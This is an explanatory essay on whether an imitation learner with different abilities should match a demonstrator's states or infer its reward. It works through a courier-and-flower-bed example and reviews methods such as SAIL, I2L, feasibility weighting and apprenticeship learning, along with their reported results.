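# Whether matching demonstrated states captures intent when the learner could act differently

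## What a demonstration tells a learner with different abilities

Imitation learning is a family of methods for training a machine from examples of a task done well instead of a written objective. A *demonstrator*, usually a person but sometimes another machine, performs the task, and a *learner* trains on the record. Engineers use these methods mostly in robotics, where showing a robot how to pick up a cup is easier than writing a formula for it. The record always contains more than the learner needs, including the demonstrator's speed, path and mistakes. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) therefore treats deciding which aspects of the behaviour to imitate as a central challenge.

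Learning from a demonstration gets harder when the demonstrator and learner have different bodies or work in different surroundings. The learner may be unable to do what the demonstrator did. It may also have ways of doing the job that the demonstrator never had, and then someone has to decide whether it should use them. It could follow the demonstrator's path, or estimate the demonstrator's goal and pursue it by its own means.

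### States, actions and rewards

A *state* is everything relevant at one moment, such as a delivery robot's position and the obstacles near it. An *action* is something the agent can choose to do in a state, such as applying a certain torque to a wheel. The *dynamics* determine which state follows when an agent takes an action in a state. They depend on the agent's body as well as its surroundings, since the same torque moves a loaded cart less far than an empty one. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A *reward* is a function that scores states or actions to represent what the demonstrator cares about, and the *return* is the total reward over a run.

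One more quantity does much of the work in this field. The *state occupancy* of a policy is the share of time it spends in each state. In the form that Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, give in their survey of learning from states alone, it is

$$\mu^{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

Here $P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$ is the probability that an agent following policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at time $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later moments count for less, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first moment has a weight of 0.1, the next 0.09, and so on.

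Occupancy matters because it determines a policy's expected return. Gangwani and Peng (2020), in *State-Only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, write this return as the reward weighted by how often the policy meets each state and action. If the reward depends only on states, the actions drop out, and two policies with the same state occupancy earn the same expected return, whatever the reward is. But occupancy ignores order. Burnwal and colleagues describe a demonstrator circling clockwise and a learner circling anticlockwise. Their occupancies are identical, though few people would call the second a good imitation of the first.

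### Why copied actions fail

Behaviour cloning, the most direct way to imitate, records which action the demonstrator took in each state and trains a policy to do the same. It assumes that the action will have the same effect for the learner. In *State Alignment-based Imitation Learning*, Liu, Ling and colleagues (2019) give the example of a slow robot learning to get through a maze from a fast robot whose actions it cannot execute. Gangwani and Peng describe a milder case, a self-driving car whose transmission differs slightly from that of the car in which people recorded the driving. Even there, the same action from the same state leads to a different next state, and the learner can soon reach states that do not appear in the demonstration.

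How badly copied actions fail depends on the learner's body. Liu and colleagues gave demonstrations from a simulated four-legged "ant" to altered ants. Behaviour cloning scored 551 on an ant with twice the density and doubled joint gearing, and 1,042 on one whose front legs were a quarter shorter. The normal ant scored about 6,150. Their own method, which follows the demonstrated states and leaves the actions to the learner, scored 5,608 and 3,306 on the same two altered ants. But on an ant of one tenth the density, behaviour cloning scored higher than their method, 4,936 to 4,335. Their explanation is that copied actions took the heavy and short-legged ants into dangerous states, whereas in the other bodies they tried, copying only made the movement less efficient. Copied actions can therefore still work after a change of dynamics, but not reliably. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) ran a harsher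 test in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, moving a policy trained by imitation into an ant with two front legs shrunk and disabled. It scored −58.8 and did not move forward, while a policy trained directly on the true reward in that body scored 315.5.

A learner that cannot copy the demonstrator's actions can instead use either the states the demonstrator visited or the reward behind the behaviour. *State matching* trains the learner to visit states that resemble the demonstrated ones, using its own actions to reach them. *Reward inference*, also called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), estimates the reward that best explains the demonstrations, and the learner then maximises that reward.

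Two mazes illustrate when the demonstrated states are a good guide for the learner and when the demonstrator's aim is a better one. In the maze that Liu and colleagues describe, the slow robot can still reach every point on the fast robot's path, only later, so matching the states works well. Fu and colleagues built a maze in which the demonstrator had to go round a wall on the left, then moved the wall so that the learner had to go round on the right. This blocked the old path, but the aim of reaching the target stayed the same.

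Neither maze includes the difficult case where the learner can still follow the demonstrated path but also has another that is better, or looks better.

### The courier and the flower bed

Suppose a courier drives a cart of parcels from a gate to a front door. A flower bed lies across the direct line. The cart cannot cross it, so the courier drives around, which takes 10 steps. The learner is a robot with legs. It could take the same path in 10 steps, or it could walk straight through the flowers in 4.

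Consider two rewards that the courier might have. Reward A charges 1 for every step and nothing else. Reward B charges 1 for every step and a further 20 for crossing the bed. With no discounting, since the trip is short, the returns are these:

| Route | Return if A is true | Return if B is true |
|---|---|---|
| Around the bed, 10 steps | −10 | −10 |
| Across the bed, 4 steps | −4 | −24 |

A learner that keeps to the demonstrated route gets −10 whether A or B is true, the same as the courier. If A is true, it could have got 6 more by crossing. If B is true, a learner that crosses kills the flowers and ends up 14 worse off than if it had stayed on the path.

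We can't tell from the recording which reward is the true one. A courier with either reward A or reward B would drive around, because the cart can't go any other way. Ten more recordings of the same cart in the same garden wouldn't help, since they would look the same.

### Why a demonstrator leaves a route alone

The walk through the flowers is a *shortcut*, a route to the demonstrated result that the learner can take but the demonstrator did not. How the learner should interpret it depends on why the demonstrator didn't take it.

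A demonstrator may avoid a route because they are unable to take it. A courier on wheels who can't cross a flower bed has to go around it, so the detour doesn't show whether the courier cares about the flowers. The courier might also be a keen gardener who would be horrified to see a robot in the bed, and the detour would look the same.

The demonstrator could also have been able to take the route but not wanted to. If the courier had legs and still walked the 10 steps, it would have taken the extra 6 for some reason, most obviously to keep off the flowers. This is the only possible explanation under which the missing route is evidence for reward B.

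A demonstrator may also avoid a route because it never occurred to them. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging, having failed to notice a cheaper and fuller packet in a dull wrapper. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The paper uses the term *choice set* for the behaviours that the person could actually have shown. A robot can get that set wrong by assuming that people have physical abilities they lack, or that they noticed every option. Similarly, a courier on foot may be able to cross a flower bed, but if they follow the paved path out of habit and never consider crossing, their detour is not evidence that they care about the flowers.

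Observers have trouble telling whether an action reflects a person's preferences, a false belief or temptation. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) models people who act on false beliefs and give in to temptation, and infers their preferences, beliefs and biases together from their movements in a small grid world. When people can make such errors, a few actions often fit more than one set of preferences.

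Psychologists have asked whether infants distinguish between what someone could not do and what she chose not to do. In a 2002 experiment, Gergely, Bekkering and Király had an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Fourteen-month-olds copied the head touch more often if her hands had been free than if she had been using them to hold a blanket around herself. The proposed explanation was that infants infer that an adult with free hands must have had some reason to use her head, while an adult with occupied hands had no choice. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, found the same pattern, with 10 of 14 infants copying the head touch when the adult's hands were free and 4 of 14 when they were occupied.

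Then they added a condition in which the adult sat wrapped in the blanket through the five-minute warm-up, so that the infants could get used to the sight. Her hands were still occupied, but 11 of 15 infants copied her. Beisert and colleagues conclude that the blanket had simply distracted the infants before. A later study, *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, also found no evidence of rational inference. The distinction between being unable and being unwilling holds whether or not infants use it. But a learner that copies selectively, apparently for good reasons, may be responding to something much simpler, such as a distraction.

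### What counts as intent

As a working definition, the demonstrator's *intent* is what the demonstrator would want this learner to do, given what this learner can do. The courier's intent is then what they would want a robot with legs to do, which may differ from what they were trying to do with the cart.

Researchers also use "intent" in other ways. Burnwal and colleagues, describing methods that separate a task's goal from how to reach it, use "intent" only for the goal. By that definition, the courier's intent is to reach the front door, and walking through the flowers satisfies it. Fu and colleagues write of inferring an agent's intentions through its reward, which is closer to the working definition but assumes that the reward is already defined for states the demonstrator could never enter. Others prefer not to go beyond the behaviour. The taxonomy *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning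 Era* (2025) says that an imitation learner is not generally meant to outperform its expert, since its job is to replicate what the expert does, though it also says that how closely the learner should match the expert is ambiguous.

The working definition depends on what the courier would want a legged robot to do, and the courier may never have considered that. If asked, they might give one answer in the abstract and another after seeing the footprints. The definition also lets the demonstrator decide, when the person who minds about the flowers may well be the householder. Its advantage is that it does not settle the dispute in advance, since it can favour the old route or the new one depending on the demonstrator.

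### Weaker, different and more capable learners

Which of these difficulties arise depends on how the learner's abilities compare with the demonstrator's. Burnwal and colleagues sort demonstrators into those that share the learner's dynamics, those that share its states but have different dynamics, and those with a different body. When the bodies differ, it may be unclear which states correspond. Researchers in animal behaviour call this the correspondence problem, and the review *Popperian Dogs* gives the example of a quail, which sees something very different when it pecks a lever than when it watches another quail do so. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem for an ant learning a maze from a moving point by comparing only location.

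Their sorting does not show whether the learner or the demonstrator is more able, which is what matters for shortcuts. A step from one state to the next is a *feasible transition* for an agent if the agent has some action that produces it. A learner is weaker than the demonstrator if its feasible transitions are only some of the demonstrator's, more capable if it can make all of the demonstrator's transitions and others, and merely different if each can make some that the other cannot. The legged robot in the garden is more capable. If a weaker learner is in the same surroundings as the demonstrator, the demonstrator could physically have taken any route the learner can take, so inability cannot explain why the demonstrator did not take it.

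Most experiments use learners that are weaker than the demonstrator or merely different. The short-legged and disabled ants are plainly weaker. Gangwani and Peng halve gravity, double the body's density or triple the friction in its joints, which makes the learner different or hampered. In *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues (2026) taught a four-legged robot to walk up to an object and pick it up. The 30 human recordings it learned from deliberately included reaches too fast or too steeply pitched for the robot to reproduce easily. Their method gives less weight to demonstrated steps that look unlike anything the robot has managed itself. On the real robot, it succeeded in 70 to 80% of trials, with ten trials for each target setting, against 10 to 30% for two comparison methods.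 This is a large gain on the practical problem of choosing which parts of a demonstration to drop, but it was already clear that the person wanted the object picked up.

Learners more capable than their demonstrators are rare in this literature. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) comes closest, with a simulated task in which agents of different shapes sweep three pieces of debris into a zone. A long stick can push all three at once and averages 48 steps in its demonstrations, while a small gripper, which often has to move them one by one, averages 111. In one experiment, the long stick learned the task from demonstrations by the gripper and two shorter sticks, all of them slower than it. But the score measures only the fraction of debris in the zone at the end, and the task contains nothing that a faster sweep could damage along the way.

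## The case for following the demonstrated states

The courier was evidently willing to take the recorded route from the gate to the front door. A robot that matches the recorded states by keeping to this route does as well as the courier whether reward A or reward B is true, so nobody has to find out whether the courier cares about flowers before letting the robot work.

Reward inference has to identify which reward the demonstrator was pursuing, and the recording may not be enough to do that. Burnwal and colleagues point out that many different rewards can explain the same optimal behaviour. A learner that follows the demonstrated states can ignore this problem. If the demonstrator's path avoids something fragile, the learner avoids it too, even if nobody thought to list it as a thing to avoid.

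There is also a safety argument, and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, a critic of imitation, gives one of its clearest statements. His essay *Against mimicry*, on the website Arbital, considers a "copycat", a system that predicts what its user would do in its situation and then does it. Christiano ultimately thinks the idea is seriously flawed, but he grants that such a system "never does anything you wouldn't do", which would rule out most catastrophes in a simple, easily understood way. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend imitation by very advanced systems, answering six arguments that an algorithm trained to imitate people could cause human extinction.

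State matching offers a weaker assurance than copying the demonstrator's actions. The assurance covers only which states the learner visits. The learner chooses its own actions, so it may take some that the demonstrator never took.

### How SAIL works

State matching is *dynamics-corrected* when the learner has to find its own actions because the demonstrator's would not work for it. An early example is state alignment-based imitation learning (SAIL), the method that Liu and colleagues tested on altered simulated ants. It combines short-range guidance on where the learner should go next with long-range guidance that corrects it if it strays.

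The short-range guide begins with a model that takes the learner's current state and predicts the next state to aim for. Liu and colleagues train it on the demonstrations. SAIL uses a variational autoencoder (VAE) for this, a network that compresses its input into a short code, adds random noise and reconstructs an output. The noise makes the model give nearly the same prediction for nearby states, so a learner that has drifted slightly gets a target back on the path. An ordinary neural network could memorise which state followed which, but a small error would take the learner off the path, where the network has no data, and the errors would build up. Predicting actions would not correct the drift either, because a robot that is 10 cm to the left of the path and repeats the demonstrated action will probably still be about 10 cm to the left afterwards.

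A setting called β controls how much the VAE smooths its predictions. On the ant with doubled density, SAIL's final score was 5,208 with β at 0.1 but 399 with β at 0.005, where the model fitted the demonstrations too closely. With an ordinary network in place of the VAE, SAIL scored −62.

Next, an *inverse dynamics model* turns the target into an action. Its inputs are two states, and its output is the action that should move the learner from one to the other. When the learner's body differs from the demonstrator's, SAIL first trains this model on random movements of the learner's own body, then updates it during training. This is the step that corrects for dynamics. If $f(s)$ is the predicted next state and $g$ is the inverse model, the suggested action is $g(s, f(s))$. SAIL treats it as a preference with some slack:

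$$p_a(a \mid s) \propto \exp\left(-\left\lVert \frac{g(s, f(s)) - a}{\sigma} \right\rVert^2\right)$$

Actions near the suggestion get a high probability, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the probability falls with distance from it.

These suggestions are reliable only near the demonstrated path. If a heavy ant ends up somewhere unlike anything in the demonstrations, the predictor has nothing to go on. SAIL's long-range guide therefore compares all the states the learner visits with all the demonstrated ones, using the Wasserstein distance. If we picture each distribution as a heap of sand spread over the states, this distance is the least work that would reshape one heap into the other, where work is the amount of sand times how far it moves. SAIL computes it in an equivalent form:

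$$W = \sup_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{demonstrator}}[\phi(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{learner}}[\phi(s)]$$

The function $\phi$ scores states, and its score may change by at most one unit per unit of distance between states. A neural network searches for the $\phi$ that separates the two distributions most. It tends to be high where the demonstrator spends more time than the learner. In a run of $T$ steps, SAIL then rewards the learner for each step from $s$ to $s'$ by

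$$r(s, s') = \frac{1}{T}\left(\phi(s') - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{demonstrator}}[\phi(s)]\right)$$

These rewards sum to $-W$ on average over a whole run, so a learner that gets more reward matches the demonstrated states better. Liu and colleagues call this part inverse reinforcement learning because it produces a reward. But the reward measures only resemblance to the demonstration, not what the demonstrator cares about, and it changes whenever the learner's behaviour does.

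Finally, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, combines the two guides. It adjusts the policy $\pi$ in small steps to maximise

$$J(\pi) = L(\pi) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\Vert\, p_a(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

$L$ is the algorithm's usual objective, computed with the Wasserstein reward. The second term measures how far the learner's action probabilities are from the suggested ones, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that term. Before this stage, SAIL trains the policy to copy the suggested actions, so the learner starts with a rough version of the behaviour.

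Liu and colleagues tested each guide alone on a simulated cheetah and a simulated humanoid, with 20 demonstrations each. The Wasserstein reward alone did worst because it does not constrain consecutive states. The suggestions alone did better, but on the humanoid they gradually failed once the learner strayed too far.

### SAIL's scores on altered bodies

Besides the altered ants, Liu and colleagues tested three altered versions of a simulated three-link swimmer. They compared SAIL with three other methods. One was behaviour cloning. Another was generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains the learner until a classifier cannot tell its states and actions from the demonstrator's. The third was AIRL, the reward-inference method of Fu and colleagues. The scores are averages over 20 trials:

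| Learner's body | SAIL | Behaviour cloning | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, double density and joint gearing | 5,608 | 551 | −1,089 | −62 |
| Ant, shorter front legs | 3,306 | 1,042 | −1,034 | −3,253 |
| Ant, one tenth density | 4,335 | 4,937 | −972 | −626 |
| Swimmer, 2.5 times density | 286 | 256 | 255 | 301 |
| Swimmer, one twentieth density | 343 | 278 | −4 | 68 |
| Swimmer, altered proportions | 288 | 249 | 228 | 283 |

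SAIL has the highest score in four of the six rows. It loses to behaviour cloning on the light ant and to AIRL on the heavy swimmer.

AIRL's poor scores on the altered ants are weak evidence that reward inference fails on new bodies, because AIRL also failed on the normal ant. Given 50 demonstrations, it scored −394 there, against 6,191 for the demonstrator. On the normal swimmer, where AIRL worked, it scored 340 and SAIL scored 336. Their scores were also close on two of the three altered swimmers. AIRL did badly on the third, the light swimmer, but several of its trials there also hit numerical errors in the simulator. These results suggest that SAIL coped with the ant's body much better than AIRL did, and that where both methods could learn the original task, changing the body often had little effect on the gap between them.

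SAIL can also work when the demonstrator's and learner's bodies differ much more. In a maze, an ant learned from a moving point by comparing only location, which makes up two of the 30 dimensions of the ant's state. The predictor gave the next position, and an inverse model trained for the ant computed the leg movements needed to reach it. After a million training steps, the success rate was 0.8. The researchers chose to leave the legs out of the comparison. That choice was easy in a maze, but it required them to judge which parts of the demonstration mattered.

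Liu and colleagues also give a small example of behavior that no reward of AIRL's form can explain. A demonstrator moves back and forth between two states, though it could stay in either. AIRL's reward for a step is the sum of one score for the state the demonstrator leaves and another for the state it enters. Moving from state 1 to state 2 beats staying in state 1 only if entering state 2 scores higher than entering state 1. Moving back beats staying in state 2 only if entering state 1 scores higher, which contradicts the first condition. SAIL can reproduce the movement because its predictor alternates the targets.

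All the scores in the table use the simulator's reward, which the learner never received. They measure how well a learner performed a task that suited both bodies. None of these learners could take a better route that was unavailable to the demonstrator, and the ant and the point moved through identical mazes. The experiments therefore support state matching as a way of handling a change of body, but they leave open whether a more capable learner should keep to the demonstrated path.

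### When the learner cannot take the same steps

SAIL works best when the learner can usually get from one demonstrated state to the next. Several later methods deal with learners that often can't.

Gangwani and Peng's indirect imitation learning (I2L) has the learner imitate its own best attempts. It keeps a buffer of the learner's past runs, five in most experiments. A network trained with the Wasserstein distance scores each state by how typical it is of the demonstration, and a run's score is the average over its states. A new run replaces the worst one in the buffer if it scores higher. The learner then trains on the buffer with AIRL, which requires actions as well as states. The learner has already carried out the buffer's actions with its own body, so they are certain to be feasible.

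The justification is an inequality. Let $\mu_D$ be the demonstrator's distribution over states and actions, $\mu_B$ the buffer's, and $f$ the reward-like function that AIRL learns. If $f$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_D}[f] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu_B}[f] - L\,W(\mu_D, \mu_B)$$

Training on the buffer raises the first term on the right, and better runs in the buffer shrink the distance in the second term. The demonstrator's actions are unknown, so in practice I2L measures only the distance between states.

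Given a single demonstration of 1,000 states, I2L scored 3,975 on a simulated cheetah with doubled density, against 923 for a version of GAIL that compares only states. With the cheetah's normal body, that version of GAIL scored higher than I2L, 5,974 to 5,240. Changing the dynamics also hurt I2L, whose score on the ant fell from 3,320 to 1,617 when gravity was halved.

Methods that compare steps, meaning pairs of consecutive states, have a different problem. Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2022), in *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity*, give the example of a demonstrator that crosses a grid diagonally and a learner that can move only horizontally or vertically. The learner can visit every square on the diagonal by passing through neighbouring squares, but it cannot reproduce any demonstrated step. A classifier trained on steps would tell the two apart perfectly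 whatever the learner did, so it would give the learner no useful signal.

Their solution is to aim for the nearest state that the learner can reach. They train a second policy, the *advisor*, which chooses an action at each demonstrated state. If the dynamics were known and nothing were random, the advisor would minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{demonstrator}}\left[\, D\big(s'_{\text{demonstrator}},\; s'_{\text{advisor}}\big)\right]$$

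where $D$ is a distance, $s'_{\text{demonstrator}}$ is the state the demonstrator reached next, and $s'_{\text{advisor}}$ is the state the learner's body would reach with the advisor's action. In realistic tasks, the method estimates closeness with a network trained to reproduce the output of a fixed random network on the demonstrated steps. Its error is small on steps like those and grows on unfamiliar ones, so the size of the error shows how far a step is from the demonstration.

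The advisor looks only one step ahead and performs poorly on its own. The learner therefore trains both to match the advisor's choices at the demonstrated states and to return to those states after leaving them. On a simulated walker with doubled mass, the advisor alone earned 7% of the demonstrator's return, while the learner earned 50%. Across the nine combinations of body and change for which Gangwani and colleagues report both, the learner earned between 50% and 84%. But on an ant in half gravity and a humanoid with doubled mass, neither their method nor the two they compared it with made much progress.

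Aiming for the nearest reachable state can be a bad idea if nearby states are dangerous. In *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics* (Cao, Hao and colleagues, 2021), a robot arm with seven joints demonstrated putting a book on the empty part of a shelf. Some demonstrations moved the book over the books already there, and others moved it around them. The learner used only three joints, which confined it to a plane, so it could move the book over the others but not around them. If it followed a path around the books as closely as it could, it might hit them.

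Cao and colleagues therefore weight each demonstration by how well the learner can follow it. They first train a policy in the learner's body to stay close to the demonstrated state at every moment. The weight of a demonstration $\xi$ with states $s^d_t$ is then

$$w(\xi) = \exp\left(\frac{-\sum_{t}\gamma^t \lVert s_t - s^d_t\rVert - C}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $s_t$ is the learner's state at time $t$, $\gamma$ discounts later errors, $\sigma$ sets how sharply the weight falls, and $C$ shifts the values so that the easiest demonstration to follow has weight 1. The learner samples demonstrations in proportion to these weights and imitates the ones it samples.

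With the simulated animals, Cao and colleagues gave the learner 25 or 50 demonstrations from each of two similar bodies and 500 from each of two very different ones. SAIL did worse than GAIL, which they attribute to SAIL following demonstrations more strictly, including those it should ignore. The weighted method had the best average in all four tasks, though its lead over an earlier weighting method was not statistically significant in two of them. The lead was significant on the robot arm.

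Feasibility weighting would change nothing for the legged robot in the garden, because the robot can follow the courier's path exactly and that demonstration therefore gets full weight. Cao and colleagues note that when a demonstrator is more restricted than the learner, its demonstrations may be feasible but not the best the learner could do. They leave this case to future work.

### Why the objective forbids shortcuts

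It is possible to prove that pure state matching rejects a shortcut whenever the learner can reproduce the demonstrated occupancy. Let $\mu_D$ now be the demonstrated state occupancy, $\mu^\pi$ the learner's occupancy under policy $\pi$, and $d$ any distance that is zero for identical distributions and positive otherwise. The learner minimises $d(\mu^\pi, \mu_D)$. If some policy $\pi_0$ reproduces the demonstrated occupancy, then

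$$d(\mu^{\pi_0}, \mu_D) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad d(\mu^{\pi}, \mu_D) > 0 \;\text{ whenever }\; \mu^{\pi} \neq \mu_D$$

A shortcut through different states has a different occupancy, so it scores worse on state matching. This is true even if the demonstrator would have been delighted with the shortcut, because the argument doesn't depend on the demonstrator's reward.

Putting the garden on a grid shows how much worse it scores. The bed lies against a wall and covers three squares by three. The count ignores discounting and includes only squares entered after leaving the gate. The courier goes three squares up, four across and three down, so each of the 10 squares has a share of 0.1. A robot that walks straight across enters three squares of flowers and then the door, each with a share of 0.25. The two routes have only the door in common, where the smaller share is 0.1.

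The *total variation distance* between two distributions is one minus their overlap. Here the distance is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. It treats all differences alike, whereas the Wasserstein distance also depends on how many squares apart the routes are. The table adds a robot that takes the courier's path at half speed, spending two moments in each square, and another robot that cuts through only the outermost row of flowers.

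| Route | Total variation | Wasserstein, in squares | Return if A is true | Return if B is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier's path, 10 steps | 0 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Courier's path at half speed, 20 steps | 0 | 0 | −20 | −20 |
| Through the outer row of flowers, 8 steps | 0.5 | 0.7 | −8 | −28 |
| Straight across, 4 steps | 0.9 | 2.7 | −4 | −24 |

The courier's path is the best choice as long as the robot can take it. But if something blocks the path just outside the bed, only the two routes through the flowers are left. A robot that matches states would then take the outer row, because it is close to where the courier went. If B is true, that is the worst route in the table. Distance from the demonstrated states does not measure harm, which was also the problem with the robot arm by the bookshelf.

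The proof applies to an ideal learner, and real bodies rarely meet its condition exactly. States in these simulations usually include speeds and joint angles, which a heavier or shorter-legged body may be unable to match. Training finds the closest match it can, so the result can depend heavily on how a method measures closeness.

### Speed and order

Both distances give the half-speed robot a perfect score, although it takes twice as long as the courier and earns half as good a return. Liu and colleagues point out the same weakness in their Wasserstein reward. If a demonstrator completes 100 fast cycles of a movement while the learner completes 10 slow ones, their state distributions are roughly the same. SAIL's short-range guide is meant to fix this by aiming for the state that the demonstrator would have reached one moment later, which a slower learner would miss.

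In their 2025 survey, Burnwal and colleagues write that methods match the stationary state distribution when the learner's dynamics differ from the demonstrator's. In *Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics* (2026), Calo, Zhang and colleagues object to relying on state occupancy because it is the same for clockwise and anticlockwise circling. They propose a distance that pairs the demonstrator's process with the learner's moment by moment, without letting either use information about the other's future, and adds up the mismatches. The learner then gets a reward for how it moves between states as well as for where it is.

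Calo and colleagues tested this method on imitation in a chain of five states, with the same dynamics for demonstrator and learner. It did better than two comparison methods when the demonstrator behaved partly at random. The current version can handle at most a few hundred states, far fewer than a walking robot would need, and they did not test it on a learner whose body differed from the demonstrator's.

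A simpler way to preserve timing in robotics is to compare the learner's state at each moment with the demonstrator's state at the same moment. Motion tracking, in which a humanoid robot or animated character follows a recording of a person, usually works this way. Cao and colleagues use the same kind of comparison to calculate their weights. Such methods must also handle movements that the robot cannot make. Takebayashi and colleagues do this on their four-legged robot with a method derived from feasibility weighting that works one step at a time.

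Preserving the timing can conflict with preserving the route. Suppose the legged robot can manage the courier's path only at half speed, and whoever arrives first waits at the door. If the robot takes the path, it is in a different square from the courier for 17 moments, from the 2nd to the 18th. If it cuts straight across the flowers, it is in a different square only for the 9 moments before the courier arrives. A learner that minimised this count would therefore walk through the flowers. The occupancy comparison would have kept it on the path because that comparison ignores speed.

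### The objection from unequal abilities

Christiano's main objection in *Against mimicry* is that a machine with different abilities often cannot imitate a person exactly, and the closest imitation may be useless. Suppose a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise the pile collapses. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs 10 seconds, while it can fail almost exactly as the person does. By many natural measures, the best imitation is to fail every time, because failing is the only part of the person's behavior that the robot can closely match.

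The arithmetic supports this for at least one common measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which GAIL minimises. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69 for distributions with nothing in common. If quick success, slow success and failure are three separate outcomes, a robot that succeeds slowly 95% of the time has a divergence of 0.66 from the person's record. A robot that always fails has a divergence of 0.59, so it counts as the better imitation.

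State matching partly avoids this objection because it ignores speed. A slow stack passes through much the same arrangements of blocks as a quick one. If the comparison uses only block positions, a robot that succeeds slowly matches the demonstration well, unlike one that always fails. This works because speed is the only thing the robot can't reproduce. If it had to stack the blocks in a different order or from another side, the states would differ too.

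The Wasserstein distance is a more general answer because it allows partial credit. As long as slow success counts as closer to quick success than failure does, the robot scores better by succeeding. (It would still do best to fail 5% of the time, like the person.) But someone has to choose a distance with this property, and that choice is a judgement about what the person cares about. In the garden, a distance that put the flower bed far from the path would have kept the robot out of the outer row, but to choose it, the engineer would already have to suspect that reward B is true. When the learner cannot match the demonstration exactly, choosing a distance brings back some of the guessing about rewards.

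Another reply is to remove the difference in abilities when collecting the demonstrations. Christiano suggests letting the user operate the machine by remote control, so that the recorded behaviour has the same form as the machine's own. A courier steering the legged robot through the garden would have to decide what to do about the flowers. Where people are poor at operating the machine directly, he proposes that another AI help them, for example by handling the basic movements. This approach requires new demonstrations on the new body, which most methods in this field are designed to avoid.

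Christiano's fallback is to maximise a reward inferred from the person's behaviour, or a rater's score for how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. He does not consider that entirely safe either. In a companion essay, *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, he looks for a way to combine imitation with maximisation, because he thinks practical AI systems will probably be very powerful in some respects and worse than people in others.

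## The case for inferring the demonstrator's reward

A policy is useful only to an agent that can carry it out. The courier's policy gives the cart a direction at each square, which a delivery drone couldn't use. But if the courier's reward subtracts 1 for every step until the parcel arrives, a cart, a legged robot and a drone can each use it to work out the best route for its own body.

This argument dates from the start of the field. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem of extracting a reward from observed optimal behaviour. They preferred rewards to policies because they considered the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

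Advocates also hope that inferring the reward will free the learner from the limits of the demonstrator's route and skill, which matching cannot do. If reward A is the true one, a legged robot that has learned it will walk straight across the flower bed. The courier would want this, because walking around the bed would waste the courier's time.

Ng and Russell began by characterising all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Some of these are useless, such as a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Any method therefore needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit.

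### Apprenticeship learning

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had in mind tasks such as driving, where people know roughly what matters but find it hard to write down the trade-offs. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, with unknown weights $w$. The return of a policy is then

$$w \cdot F(\pi), \qquad F(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\Big]$$

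where $F(\pi)$ collects the expected total of each feature over a run. If the vector $w$ has length at most 1, the learner's return and the demonstrator's differ by at most the distance between their feature totals. A learner that matches those totals does as well as the demonstrator, and it doesn't need to know which weights are the true ones.

Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026), in *ConTraIRL*, write the objective of apprenticeship learning as

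$$\min_{\pi}\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{demonstrator}}[r(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{learner}}[r(s)]$$

The inner step finds the reward under which the learner falls furthest behind the demonstrator, and the outer step finds the policy that minimizes this shortfall. SAIL's Wasserstein distance has the same form, with its function $\phi$ in place of $r$. Apprenticeship learning is therefore also a kind of matching, but of feature totals instead of states.

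In the garden, the features could be the number of steps and whether the route crosses the flower bed. The courier's totals are 10 and 0. A robot that matches them may take any 10-step route that avoids the bed, so it has more freedom than under state matching. But exact matching still rules out the walk across the bed. It also penalises a robot that follows the courier's path at double speed, with totals of 5 and 0, although this is an improvement under both A and B.

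The faster robot can satisfy the objective above if the engineer considers only rewards that penalize each step, since the robot then does better under all of them. The shortcut cannot satisfy it while B is still a candidate, because crossing loses 14 under B, so the learner has to settle on a reward before it can take the shortcut.

### A helicopter that outflew its pilot

The best-known case of a learner surpassing its demonstrator comes from the same research group. Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, recorded an expert pilot flying aerobatics with a radio-controlled helicopter. They treated each imperfect recording as a noisy, unevenly timed attempt at the same intended trajectory, and estimated that trajectory from all the attempts. The helicopter then flew the estimated trajectory by itself and did better than the pilot's demonstrations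 in every case. Its manoeuvres included the first autonomous loops and tic-tocs, in which a helicopter swings back and forth like an inverted pendulum.

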